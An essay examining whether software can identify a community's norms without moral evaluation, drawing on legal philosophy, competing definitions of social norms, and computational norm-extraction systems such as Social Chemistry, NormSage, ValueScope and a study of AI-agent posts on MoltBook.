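# Can a Community's Norms Be Identified by Data Processing Alone?

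## The question and the argument to be tested

Every lasting group of people has norms, which are rules that members follow or endorse partly because they believe that other members follow these rules and expect the same of them. Norm identification means establishing which norms a community holds. The result is a norm report, a statement that community C holds norm N. Anthropologists, pollsters and juries have long done this work, and software now does some of it by processing survey answers, online conversation and other text. On the descriptive view, the work is purely descriptive, much like a census, and a computer could do all of it without relying on anyone's moral opinion. The alternative is that somebody has to judge what is right or wrong, or better or worse, somewhere between the raw data and the finished report.

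Suppose a judge must apply a statute against public conduct that "offends community standards" to a defendant who filmed strangers weeping at a graveside and posted the video online. The judge has her own opinion, but she reads the statute as referring to the community's opinion, so she asks a program what people in the county think of filming strangers at a funeral. The program returns a single sentence stating that most residents think it wrong and expect one another not to do it.

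Courts already make findings of roughly this kind, often relying only on the judge's own sense of things. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, Judge Wood dismissed a claim over a television advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet in return for Pepsi points, because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken it for an offer. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, asks what tools the law had given her for knowing what the teenagers in Pepsi's audience thought. He proposes using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He reran three published studies of lay judgment with models in place of the human subjects. Across nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced the main patterns in the human answers, though they exaggerated some effects and shrank others. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, likewise suggest that courts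 use the output of such models as evidence of common norms and expectations. Neither proposal would let a model decide the case. Arbel offers a reference point, and Hacohen and Elkin-Koren warn against treating the output as a definitive answer. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* reports that at least one American judge has already asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of a word.

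A language model's output may reflect people's opinions because of how the model is trained. During training, the model receives an enormous amount of text and, at each point, guesses the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text. If people who write about filming mourners at funerals mostly call it disrespectful, "disrespectful" becomes a likelier continuation than "charming", and the model's answers come to follow what its sources wrote. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite an older and simpler demonstration with word embeddings, which represent each word as a position in a numerical space based on the words that appear around it. "Nurse" and "librarian" were near female words, and "engineer" and "carpenter" were near male ones. Such associations had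 a correlation of 0.5 with actual gender gaps in employment, a real but loose relationship that accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the employment figures.

### Description, prediction and moral evaluation

The sentence the judge got back is a description. It is true if most residents think the filming wrong and expect others to refrain, and false otherwise. A prediction concerns people whose views are not yet on record, such as that about eighty of the next hundred residents will object to the video. The claim that filming mourners *is* wrong is a moral evaluation. Someone who sees no harm in the video can consistently accept the description and the prediction, and a fierce critic of the video can reject both if most residents turn out not to mind it.

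Hacohen and Elkin-Koren describe a 2013 UN Women campaign that illustrates this. Its images placed a Google search bar over women's mouths, filled with misogynistic phrases that Google's autocomplete had suggested for searches about women. Those suggestions reflected searches that people had really made. The campaigners treated them as good evidence of a prejudice, which they condemned. They would have had much less to condemn if they had thought the suggestions misrepresented what people searched for.

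In *Law Without Mind*, the law professor Davis (2018) separates descriptive and predictive claims about morality from "substantive moral judgments", which are judgments about what is in fact moral or immoral. He observes that morality is partly a social practice, so there are social facts about it, meaning facts about what people in a group do, believe or expect. Such facts are true whatever their moral merit. In *Legality, Morality, Duality*, Davis (2014) had already drawn on the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's view that these facts depend on "what people think, intend, claim, say, or do", and had added that stating them requires only description. On this account, AI may come to describe people's moral beliefs and predict their moral judgments better than people can, and may even find the moral arguments that will persuade them, while remaining unable to make a substantive moral judgment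 of its own.

Davis assumes this inability more than he proves it. He argues that computers so far only work out means to goals that people give them, and that philosophers agree on too little to give a machine its principles. In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) adds that moral judgment may need a first-person point of view, which a machine may never have. He also remarked in 2018 that AI had not learned to make arguments that would persuade a moral philosopher, but this was before today's chatbots and is weak evidence now. The descriptive view does not depend on any of these arguments. It concerns what the task requires, and counting ballots, for example, requires no moral judgment even when the clerk is capable of it.

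### Where evaluation could enter

Evaluation could enter norm identification at three places, which are easy to confuse. The most obvious is the community itself, whose members make the moral judgments that the program records as data. A resident who calls the graveside video vile is evaluating it, but the program can count her answer without evaluating the video, just as a stenographer can type a witness's lie without lying. This kind of evaluation is compatible with the descriptive view, since the members' judgments are what the program describes.

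The people who build the system also make choices, and some of these may be moral ones. Davis gives the example of engineers who tell a self-driving car to minimise legal liability in a crash. Because damages depend partly on lost income, the car would tend to protect high earners over low earners. The engineers would have taken a position on whose life to protect, perhaps without noticing, since the target looks purely technical. Similarly, someone building a norm-finding program has to decide whose answers go in, and how many people must agree before the program reports that "the community" thinks something.

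Davis argues that whether to adopt the most common reading of the law is itself a moral question, since a popular view may come from shared error or prejudice. Reporting that a view is the most common seems to need no such moral judgment. It is less clear whether reporting it as the view of the community needs one when 45 per cent of the members disagree.

The program might also make a moral judgment of its own. This is easy to spot if a judge asks what the county thinks and the program returns "filming mourners is wrong". Davis raises a subtler problem. People make decisions for mixed reasons, including moral conviction, prudence, mental shortcuts and bias, so a program that learns morality from their decisions has to separate the moral part from the rest. He doubts that it could do so "without making independent moral judgments", which would defeat the purpose of predicting other people's.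 His doubt has some force when the data are court rulings, since a judge's real motives often stay hidden, but less when residents have answered a direct question about whether they think something is wrong. Sorting motives also seems to be at least as much psychology as ethics. Finding that a judge ruled as she did because she feared reversal requires evidence about the judge, not an opinion on whether that was a good reason.

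So the descriptive view fails if the builders cannot avoid making moral choices, or if the program cannot avoid making moral judgments. Moral judgments made by the community, however many, do not count against the view.

### What turns on it in law

How much a judge could delegate to such a program depends partly on what law is. Davis's 2019 essay sets out legal philosophers' three main answers. Exclusive legal positivists, among them Joseph Raz and Scott Shapiro, hold that social facts alone determine the content of the law. If they are right, a program that got the social facts right could in principle identify the law. Inclusive legal positivists, of whom H.L.A. Hart is the most famous, agree that the law rests ultimately on social facts, but add that those facts may require judges to make moral judgments. For example, social facts may determine whether the American constitutional ban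 on cruel and unusual punishment requires judges to consult the practices of the time when it was adopted or to decide whether a punishment today really is cruel. A program could look up those practices, but that would not settle the moral question. Natural lawyers, such as Ronald Dworkin and Lon Fuller, hold that saying what the law is requires moral judgment. On Dworkin's view, a judge considers both how well each reading fits the existing legal sources and how well it justifies them morally, so a program might assess fit and still leave justification to the judge.

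These theories give different weight to the sentence on the judge's screen. An exclusive positivist can read "community standards" as referring to a social fact, so the norm report supplies most of what the judge needs to say what the statute means. An inclusive positivist would first ask whether legal officials take the phrase to mean what the community believes or what a decent community ought to believe. For Dworkin, the report could be only one consideration among several. Davis himself defends what he calls legal dualism, the view that the best account of law depends on the purpose of the person asking. He favors positivism for someone who only wants to describe law or predict rulings, and natural law for someone who looks to law for moral guidance, as he thinks judges do. The choice of theory affects how much a court would gain from a program that could identify norms without evaluating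 them, but it doesn't settle whether a program can do so.

### The argument in numbered form

The case for the descriptive view has four premises.

1. That a community holds a norm is a social fact.
2. It is possible to report such a fact without moral evaluation.
3. Investigators can collect enough evidence of it as data.
4. Turning the data into a finding needs no moral choice.

Therefore, software can carry out norm identification without moral evaluation.

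Practical use depends on a further claim, which does not follow from the other four:

5. The user needs only the finding, and not a judgment of its worth or of what it requires in a new case.

Anyone who accepts (1) to (4) must accept the conclusion, so an objector must say which premise is false. Davis's distinction supports (1) and (2), because a claim about what a society believes about morality describes a social fact. It does not support (3), which he has doubts about. He thinks that moral judgments are "local", meaning sensitive to their setting, so data from one setting may be a poor guide to another. For example, thousands of answers about photography at weddings might reveal little about photography at funerals.

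The builders' choices bear mainly on (4). According to (4), none of the choices that analysts cannot avoid is a moral one. Non-moral choices, such as a sample size or a margin of error, are consistent with (4). A verdict by the program would count against (2) if nobody could word the report without evaluating, and against (4) if the program had to evaluate in order to sort its data.

Claim (5) can fail even if the argument above it is sound, and whether it fails depends on the user. Davis compares how different people handle a legal question that has several defensible answers. Someone who merely describes the law can list them all, and an investor considering buying a business can assign odds to each and work out the cost, but a judge has to pick one. Suppose the program reports that 55 per cent of the county objects to the graveside video and 45 per cent does not. A sociologist can publish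 that figure, and a video platform can use it to estimate the risk of a lawsuit, but the judge still has to convict or acquit. According to Davis, even Shapiro, an exclusive positivist, accepts that a judge who applies a standard such as unreasonableness may have to make a moral judgment, although Shapiro denies that saying what the law is ever requires one.

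## What makes a rule a community's norm

According to premise (1), it is a social fact that a community holds a norm. Testing this requires asking which facts a norm consists of. Philosophers disagree about that, but they mostly agree on what to distinguish from a norm.

A norm depends partly on what a community's members believe others do and expect, which distinguishes it from a regularity, a personal attitude or a social value. A regularity is a pattern in what people do, whether or not anyone thinks it is required. A personal attitude is what an individual approves or disapproves of, whatever others think. A social value is something that people in a community widely think is important, and more specific norms may follow from it.

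Each of these can exist without the others. At one bus stop, for example, the only shelter is a long, narrow awning, and on wet days passengers stand under it in a line. They wouldn't mind if somebody stood elsewhere and boarded first, so the line is only a regularity. At a second stop, passengers scramble for the door. Most of them privately think that people should wait their turn, but each assumes that nobody else cares, so they don't queue even though their personal attitudes favour it. They may also all value fairness without having any rule about boarding, since numbered tickets or a lottery would be as fair as a line. At a third stop, people queue and glare at anyone who doesn't, although most of them privately consider queueing a waste of time that serves nothing they value. They have a norm that few of them personally approve of. If they start walking to an earlier, empty stop to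 avoid waiting their turn, the queue may disappear while the norm remains.

### A pattern and a critical attitude

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal positivist H.L.A. Hart gave one of the best-known accounts of what turns a pattern of behavior into a rule. He was partly arguing against the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had proposed defining law as a prediction of what courts will do, because that is all a "bad man" who wants to avoid punishment would care about. Hart thought this definition left out the people who accept a rule and use it to guide their conduct. Someone watching traffic from a rooftop could learn that a red light is a sign that drivers will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, but the drivers treat the light as a reason to stop.

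On Hart's account, a group has a social rule when its members generally behave in a certain way and take a critical attitude towards departures from it. They criticise people who deviate, press them to conform, and regard the deviation itself as a good reason for the criticism. They need not feel any special compulsion. The attitude appears mainly in what they say, such as when they use the words "ought" and "must" or admit that they were in the wrong.

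An investigator at the bus stop would therefore need to see both that most passengers queue and what happens when somebody pushes in. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Bicchieri describes an experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to cut into lines at ticket counters. People reacted very negatively in more than half of the cases, with anything from dirty looks to shoves. A shove alone is weak evidence of a rule, because people also shove when they are merely annoyed at losing time. Hart's account requires some sign that people regard the complaint as legitimate, such as the student apologising or making an excuse instead of asking why anyone objects.

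### Conditional preferences

Hart's definition leaves open why people conform. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, makes their reasons part of the definition. She is interested in situations where each person could gain by breaking a rule but everyone would lose if all did. In her example, the prisoner's dilemma, two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, but someone who defects on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Boarding a bus can have the same structure, since everyone does better in an orderly queue than in a scramble, but a person who jumps the queue does better still. People who cared only about their own payoffs would always defect, but someone who follows a norm of cooperation prefers to cooperate as long as others do. This turns the situation into a coordination problem, where the outcome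 depends on what people expect of one another.

A rule is then a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
- They prefer to conform to it, provided they believe (a) that enough other people conform and (b) that enough other people expect them to conform.

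For some people, (b) must include the belief that the others would like them to conform and might reward or punish them. Bicchieri calls everyone who meets the two conditions a conditional follower. The norm exists if there are enough conditional followers, and the population follows it if enough of them also believe that (a) and (b) are true. A norm can thus exist where hardly anybody acts on it. Her example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in his debt. An observer would rarely have seen them return a favour, but the night-time repairs make no sense without a norm of returning favours.

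To establish such a norm, an investigator has to find out what people would do if their expectations changed. Watching them is not enough. Philadelphians wear warm clothes in winter and expect other Philadelphians to do the same, but they would wear coats even if nobody else did. Bicchieri calls such a pattern a custom. Wearing very high heels because fashionable people do is a "descriptive norm", since it depends on what others wear, but nobody reproaches a woman for wearing flat shoes. For a social norm, the investigator needs to know what people expect others to do, what they believe others think they ought to do, and whether they would still conform if those beliefs changed. The best evidence on the last point comes from experiments in which researchers tell one group how earlier participants behaved and tell a control group nothing. Asking people what they would do if others stopped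 is easier but less precise. The investigator must also learn whose opinions matter to the people being studied. Bicchieri mentions a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and killed his daughter there, regardless of his Italian neighbours' opinion, over a code of honour that mattered to relatives and friends in his home village.

Bicchieri's definition creates a problem for the judge who wants to know about filming mourners, because it separates moral rules from social norms. When people hold a rule as a moral one, their obedience does not depend on what others do or think. If nearly everyone in the county would refuse to film a funeral even if all their neighbours did it, the county would have no social norm against such filming in her sense. A program built on her definition would therefore overlook some of the county's firmest convictions. Any definition that requires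 people to conform partly because of others has a milder form of this problem.

### Shared attitudes

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood avoid this result in their 2013 book Explaining Norms. As Gaus (2014), in *Explaining Norms*, a review with the same title, sets out their account, a principle is a norm within a group if and only if:

- a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes corresponding to the principle, and
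- a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have them.

Normative attitudes include believing that people ought to do something, holding them to it, and reacting with feelings such as resentment and guilt. The account covers both moral norms, which members hold for reasons that don't depend on any existing practice, and social norms, which they hold partly because of the practice. Oxford dons, for example, pass the port to the left partly because that is the custom at Oxford. The county's convictions about funerals would count as norms whether they are moral or social.

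The definition no longer includes conduct, and Brennan and his co-authors defend this with thought experiments. A group of friends meets regularly for lunch at Imelda's Inn, but they would hate to think that anyone felt obliged to come, so they have a shared practice but no norm. Nearly all the "Moldovans" think it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools, disapprove of people who do it, and feel guilty when they do it themselves. Most of them do it anyway, wrongly believing that others refrain. Brennan and his co-authors say the Moldovans do have a norm. On Hart's account there would be no rule here, because there is no general conformity. Bicchieri's definition also seems to yield no norm, since the Moldovans prefer not to comply even though they believe that others comply and disapprove of offenders.

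Two further cases challenge the idea that a community's norms depend on its members' conditional preferences. Many of the "Chastians", a chaste people, secretly have a conditional preference for a much less chaste code, but it would be strange to call that code their norm. The "Philanthropians" nearly all judge that one must give half of one's income to feed the poor, but they have no desire, conditional or otherwise, to do so. Henderson (2014), in a *Book Review* of the same work, doubts that the Philanthropians make psychological sense, since they supposedly disapprove of people who keep their money yet don't care what other people do with it. I expect most readers to share this doubt, so the Moldovans are the more convincing example.

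A survey could supply most of the evidence this account needs. It would have to establish how many people think passengers ought to queue, and how many know that many others think so. Researchers might still need to watch the bus stop, but only to check that respondents were telling the truth.

The account appears compatible with premise (1), although Brennan and his co-authors call it "non-reductive". Gaus takes this to mean that norms contain a normative element that cannot be reduced to desires or social facts, in which case no count of social facts could fully establish a norm. But Henderson points out that the normative element lies in what the members think. They must judge that people ought to act in a certain way, which is more than wanting them to, and such judgments are as much social facts as desires are. Whether people really ought to act that way is a separate matter, and the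 principle may be "simply awful".

### One town on which the accounts disagree

Suppose an investigator surveys all 1,000 adults in a town about queueing for the bus, and gets these results:

| Finding | Adults |
|---|---|
| Queue for the bus | 850 |
| Think that people ought to queue | 300 |
| Believe that most others think people ought to queue | 800 |
| Would queue if others did and expected it, but not otherwise | 700 |

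By Bicchieri's definition, the town has a norm of queueing, and people follow it. At least 500 of the 700 conditional followers must also be among the 800 who believe that others think they ought to queue. They can also see that others queue.

If "a significant proportion" means a majority, there is no norm on Brennan and his co-authors' account, because only 300 people think that anyone ought to queue. The 800 also cannot *know* that most of their neighbours think so, because it is false. Social psychologists call this sort of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. If 25 per cent is a significant proportion, the first condition is met, and the remaining question is whether people who overestimate the support for a rule can still know that it has enough.

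On Hart's account, somebody has to observe how passengers at a bus stop respond to queue-jumping before they can tell whether the town has a rule against it. If passengers let queue-jumpers pass in silence, the town has only a habit of queueing. If they usually protest and the queue-jumpers usually apologise, the town probably has a rule, though this may be less certain if most of the protesters are saying only what they think the others want to hear.

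The gap between the 300 and the 800 is large but realistic. Bicchieri reports that in an Oregon study in the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

More data would not settle whether the town has a norm, because people who accept every number in the table can still mean different things by the word. An investigator can avoid the dispute by reporting the components separately. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes an AI system that does something similar, recording how common an act is separately from how people evaluate it. The paper contrasts this with a definition that requires enough members of a community both to follow an instruction and to demand that others follow it. If cheating were widespread, that definition would imply that there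 was no norm against it, however many people condemned it.

### A test on posts by AI agents

What a researcher counts as a norm can also determine how to read a striking result. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms on MoltBook, a Reddit-like social network where AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on their own) write the posts and humans can only watch. Their dataset covers 148,000 agents and just over a million posts from the site's first month, in early 2026. They took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts and used an algorithm to group similar posts within each community into clusters. A language model then read the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster and judged whether they followed a norm. It judged that they did in 406 of 861 clusters (47 per cent), and 130 of the 189 communities had at least one such cluster.

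The model's instructions defined a norm as a "structured format" peculiar to the community, such as a fixed order of fields or a required opening tag, and didn't mention approval, expectations or criticism. The 406 clusters are therefore evidence only of regularities, which Hart's account requires in part but Brennan and his co-authors don't require at all. The clusters don't establish norms in Bicchieri's sense either, because the agents may write similar posts regardless of what other agents do, just as Philadelphians wear similar coats. For instance, the agents may run on the same few models or have similar instructions from their owners. An experimenter could test for conditional preferences by showing some agents a feed with the format removed and seeing whether they stopped using it too.

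Feng and colleagues checked the model's labels against an independent signal. More than half of the posts belonged to "mbc-20", a token-trading scheme whose posts carry a line of code that a simple text search can detect. When the model's summary of a cluster's norm mentioned the scheme, nearly all the posts in that cluster contained the code; otherwise, almost none did. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a template, but it is no evidence that any agent regarded the template as required.

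A separate measure comes closer to Hart's account. Feng and colleagues looked for verbal objections to mbc-20 posts in 160 communities that were not about cryptocurrency or token trading. They found 886 posts that discussed the scheme, of which 305, about a third, were complaints. One agent complained of spam and "zero actual conversations". These complaints are criticism, but Hart's account also requires the agents to treat the breach of a shared rule as their reason for complaining, and some of them may simply have found the posts tedious. Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the scheme without having received any of its posts. Feng and colleagues interpret this as enforcement across community boundaries, but the complaints could equally be commentary on the state of the site.

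The two measures also concern different rules, since one finds templates that agents followed and the other finds objections to posts that agents thought out of place. Neither tests whether agents objected when a post broke its own community's template, which would connect the two halves of Hart's account. Some of the 406 clusters consist of mbc-20 posts. A rule can be a norm in one population and not in another, so these clusters don't by themselves contradict the objections. But mbc-20 posts also appeared in 47 of the 160 other communities, and the clustering method could count a large enough batch of them as a norm of the same community that was complaining about them.

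### Whether choosing a definition is a moral choice

None of these accounts requires a norm to be good. Bicchieri's examples include child marriage and honour killing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes many norms as inefficient and even widely unpopular. Given a definition of a norm, whether a community holds one depends only on what its members do, think and expect. But the investigator has to choose the definition, because facts about the community do not determine it.

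People usually choose between definitions of a norm for theoretical reasons. Brennan and his co-authors test a definition by asking whether it matches what we would naturally call a norm. Gaus thinks this is a poor test for a concept meant to explain behaviour. He argues that Bicchieri's definition has generated surprising hypotheses that experiments support, and that this matters more than whether it classifies the Moldovan case correctly. Bicchieri offers her definition as a "rational reconstruction", which replaces a vague everyday concept with a precise one and must yield testable predictions. Choosing a definition in this way is like deciding whether to classify viruses as living things, where biologists can disagree, and choose badly, without making a moral mistake.

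The legal philosopher John Finnis argued in his 1980 book Natural Law and Natural Rights that describing social life takes more than this. His argument begins with Hart's own method. People in different times and places use words like "law" in such different ways that a theorist can't just copy their usage. She has to select her concepts, and she does so according to what she thinks is important. Hart thought it important how rules look to the people who accept them. But people accept rules for different reasons, including long-term self-interest, habit, a wish to do as others do, and a belief that the rules are morally justified. Finnis took the central case to be the viewpoint of people who regard the law as morally binding and whose moral thinking is reasonable. To describe law from that viewpoint, a theorist needs her own views about what is good for people and what reason requires of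 them.

Someone who applied this to norms might say that the central cases are rules that members accept for good reasons, and that the town's queue is a peripheral case because it rests largely on a mistake about what the neighbours think. To sort norms this way, she would have to judge which reasons were good.

Positivists reply that importance is different from goodness. A historian can call the Black Death the most important event of the fourteenth century without thinking well of it. In a postscript published in 1994, after his death, Hart maintained that a theorist can describe how participants see a rule, including their moral reasons for accepting it, without sharing their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* asks separately whether general theories of law can be free of values and whether they can be free of moral values. A positivist can answer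 no to the first and yes to the second, since clarity, simplicity and predictive success are values but not moral ones.

I think the positivists have the stronger argument about how to identify norms. Even for Finnis, a watered-down case is still a case, much as an unjust law is still a law in a secondary sense. His argument is about which norms a theory should treat as central. But an investigator can record that the town has a norm of queueing, in Bicchieri's sense, without ranking it against other norms.

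Finnis's point has more force when somebody chooses a definition for a practical purpose. Suppose the town fines people for breaking its norms, and a man pushes his way onto the bus. On Bicchieri's definition he has broken a norm, but on the other account, with a majority as the threshold, no such norm exists. A court that picks one of these definitions therefore also decides whether he is fined. It could hardly choose well without asking what would justify the fine, such as his upsetting expectations that people rely on or his doing something most of them think wrong. That question is at least partly moral, but it is about what the town should punish, and answering it does not change the numbers in the table. Premise (1) is therefore defensible as long as the norm report specifies which sense of "norm" it uses. If the judge learns only that the town "has a norm", she may mistake someone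 else's choice about what to punish for a fact about the town.

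## How software extracts norms from text

A norm report needs evidence even if it specifies which sense of "norm" it uses. Most programs that produce these reports get their evidence from text, so premises (3) and (4), about collecting the evidence and turning it into a finding, depend on what the programs do with that text.

### One thread, seven steps

Suppose the judge's county has a public message board. Dan drives past a burial and posts a video of the strangers there. Mel replies that you don't film people at a graveside. Dan apologises and deletes the video, but Raj writes that he saw no harm in the video, since anyone on the road could have watched the burial. The table shows the full procedure applied to this thread.

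| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Choose a community and a body of text | Adults living in the county; two years of public threads on the board |
| Find passages that express approval, disapproval or sanction | Mel's rebuke, Dan's apology, Raj's defence |
| Turn them into candidate norms | A: "It is wrong to film mourners at a graveside." B: "People should delete posts that upset others." C: "It is fine to film a burial from a public road." |
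| Merge duplicates | A absorbs "It's disrespectful to video a burial", from another thread |
| Check each candidate against its source | A: Mel states it and Dan accepts it. B: Dan acts on it but nobody states it, so the program drops it. C: Raj states it |
| Estimate how widely each holds | Of 71 posters who took a side on filming burials, 62 (87 per cent) objected and 9 did not, so the program keeps A and drops C |
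| Validate against human judges | Of 20 residents, 17 say that most people in the county think such filming wrong |

Some of these steps are difficult. Mel's sentence doesn't determine how general the candidate norm should be. "It is wrong to intrude on people's grief" fits the thread just as well, and it would also cover a reporter who knocks on a widow's door. Merging duplicates is also difficult. Programs usually convert each sentence into an embedding, like those described earlier for single words, and treat sentences with very close embeddings as the same norm. "It is wrong to film a burial" and "It is fine to film a burial" share nearly all their words, so a program could merge a norm with its opposite if its threshold for closeness is too loose.

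To make a claim about a community rather than a single thread, a program has to estimate how widely a norm holds. Here the estimate covers 71 people who chose to post, and they may not resemble the rest of the county. It also covers only what they think of the filming. Under Bicchieri's definition, the program would still have to find out whether they expect one another to refrain, and whether they would refrain even without that expectation. Most of the systems described below skip this step or guess instead.

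### Rules of thumb written by hand

People did most of the work in the best-known early collection of norms. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) gathered 104,000 one-line situations from the titles of posts on two Reddit forums where people confess or ask whether they were in the wrong, from the headlines of the advice column Dear Abby, and from a set of short everyday stories. Crowd workers read a situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" it brought to mind, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to combine a judgment with an action, make sense without the situation, and be neither too narrow nor too vague. A typical example is "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". The workers wrote 292,000 rules in total.

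They also labelled the rules on twelve dimensions, including whether the action is legal and how much cultural pressure people feel about it. For one label, "anticipated agreement", workers guessed how widely a rule holds by choosing among five bands, from under 1 per cent of people to over 90 per cent. These guesses were not very stable. As a baseline for testing their language models, Forbes and colleagues drew human-written rules at random and had raters judge whether the labels fitted. The anticipated agreement labels scored only 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for legality. Some of the misses were presumably by a single band, but a court would care about the difference between "about half" and "most".

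Workers write the rules of thumb from what they already believe about acceptable conduct, prompted by a post's title, so the rules are not strictly extracted from text. On one of the two forums, readers vote on who was in the wrong, which is direct evidence of what that community thinks, but Forbes and colleagues didn't use the votes. Their collection therefore describes norms as 137 qualified workers understood them. Of these workers, 89 per cent were white and 94 per cent had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America, but that is a much larger group than the one they asked.

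Models trained on the collection could learn to write such rules. Raters scored the best model's rules for new situations at 2.78 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 1.25 for randomly chosen rules.

### Prompting a model with a conversation

Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NORMSAGE*, replaced the workers with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the one-line situations with conversations. Their sources included American and British television comedies about immigrant families, a documentary about a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio, and a large set of Chinese phone calls, text messages and online videos. They cut the transcripts into pieces of five lines and processed each piece in four stages:

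- **Discovery.** A prompt gives GPT-3 the dialogue and asks which norms it involves. In the stronger version, the prompt also includes a template for the answer or the speakers' cultures, which GPT-3 has picked out of a Wikipedia summary of the programme.
- **Correctness.** A second prompt asks GPT-3 whether the candidate is "a correct/acceptable social norm", yes or no, and why. The program compares the probabilities of the two answers and discards the candidate if "yes" gets less than 0.7.
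- **Grounding.** A third prompt asks whether the conversation entails the norm, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. A conversation in which somebody breaks the norm counts as relevant. The program discards candidates that score below 0.6 for relevance.
- **Merging.** The program drops a candidate if the similarity between its embedding and that of an existing norm exceeds 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

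The program derived more than 20,500 norms, 1,250 of them specific to a culture. In one scene, for example, a self-important customer talks over a property manager, and the program derived the norm that people should listen to others and give them a chance to speak.

Fung and colleagues tested the method on 100 pieces of English dialogue. Ten crowd workers per example rated the norms from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without knowing which method had produced them, and picked the best ones. The stronger version of NormSage scored 4.6 for correctness, and its norms were among the best in 70 per cent of cases. GPT-3 without the template or the checks scored 2.8 for correctness, and its norms were among the best in 26 per cent. Retrieving the closest rule from Social Chemistry scored 3.9 for correctness but was among the best in 6 per cent, mainly because rules written for Reddit titles often didn't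 fit the conversation.

The self-check did less well when Fung and colleagues tested it separately. They collected 100 norms on which at least three workers agreed, half labelled correct and half incorrect. GPT-3 classified 81 per cent correctly. T0pp, a model one-sixteenth the size, classified 82 per cent correctly and was clearly better at ranking correct norms above incorrect ones (92 per cent of the time, against 85). Fung and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 tended to accept these norms because it had written them. If so, a program should check candidate norms with a different model from the one that wrote them. Grounding was 80 per cent accurate on another 100 examples when the prompt named the speaker. Without a name, accuracy fell to 68 per cent, since one person often breaks a norm while another defends it, as Dan and Mel do.

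NormSage doesn't estimate how widely a norm holds. It stores a confidence score with each norm, but a score of 0.9 means that GPT-3 gave "yes" nine times the probability of "no", not that nine people in ten accept the norm. A single conversation also doesn't contain much evidence of how widely a norm holds. Some of the culture-specific entries aren't norms in any of the senses discussed earlier. For example, the entry that a heavier lunch is more common in Taiwanese culture describes at most a regularity.

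Later projects extended the method in different directions. The *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Context Grounding of Conversations* (2024) produced 63,000 norm descriptions for 23,500 real conversations. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) dropped the conversations in *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, arguing that they cover few topics and may not exist for every culture. They instead described 28,804 imaginary situations by details such as the speakers' ages, relationship and location. ChatGPT then stated the norms that would apply in one of six cultures, producing 155,929 norms in all. There is no source to check these norms against. They record ChatGPT's impression of, say, Afghan customs, which may be accurate, but the program did not find it in Afghan text.

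### Measuring approval instead of listing rules

*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from how a community reacts to behaviour. It adapts the return potential model, which the social psychologist Jay Jackson introduced in the 1960s. The model treats a norm as a curve. The horizontal axis shows how much of a behaviour a person engages in, and the vertical axis shows how much the group approves or disapproves.

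Members of a book club might rate how long one person talks during a meeting, giving silence −1, ten minutes +3, half an hour +1 and a full hour −4. Plotted as a curve, these ratings peak at ten minutes, the point of maximum return, or the ideal amount of talking. Subtracting the total disapproval (5) from the total approval (4) gives a potential return difference of −1, so this club regulates talking slightly more by disapproval than by approval. The model also has terms for how strongly members react (intensity) and how far they agree with one another (crystallization). A list of rules would record only "don't talk too much" and omit these measurements.

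Park and colleagues drew such curves for 13 Reddit communities about gender, politics, science and finance. They chose six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. They needed to place every comment on each dimension and measure how the community would receive it.

For the position, GPT-4 compared pairs of comments and picked, for example, the more formal one. The team trained a small model on these choices and scored each comment by how often it won. (For verbosity, they just counted characters.) For the reception, they trained another model for each community to predict a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, given the comment, the title of the post and the time. The height of the curve over any range of formality is then the average predicted score of the comments in that range:

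mean approval = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ_N) / N

where N is the number of comments in the range and each ψ is one comment's predicted score.

Comments that differ in formality usually differ in other ways too, so a raw average could reflect their content or timing. Park and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each comment at five levels of one dimension while keeping its content, and compared the predicted scores. In their example, rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" raises its formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted score from 2 to 5. They attribute the higher score to the added formality.

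The curves look plausible because they match the communities' written rules. In the politics communities, approval is nearly flat from neutral to formal comments and drops steeply as comments become casual. On r/askscience, where users put questions to scientists, approval peaks at serious and very supportive comments. The preference for supportiveness is much weaker on r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience. However, a newcomer could have learned the clearest of these findings by reading the rules in the sidebar.

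Each step adds some error. The model that predicts votes ranked pairs of real comments correctly 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People who knew the communities judged 71 per cent of the rewritten comments suitable for posting there, compared with 91 per cent of the originals. The curves are therefore based on predicted votes for comments that nobody posted, some of which regular users would have found odd.

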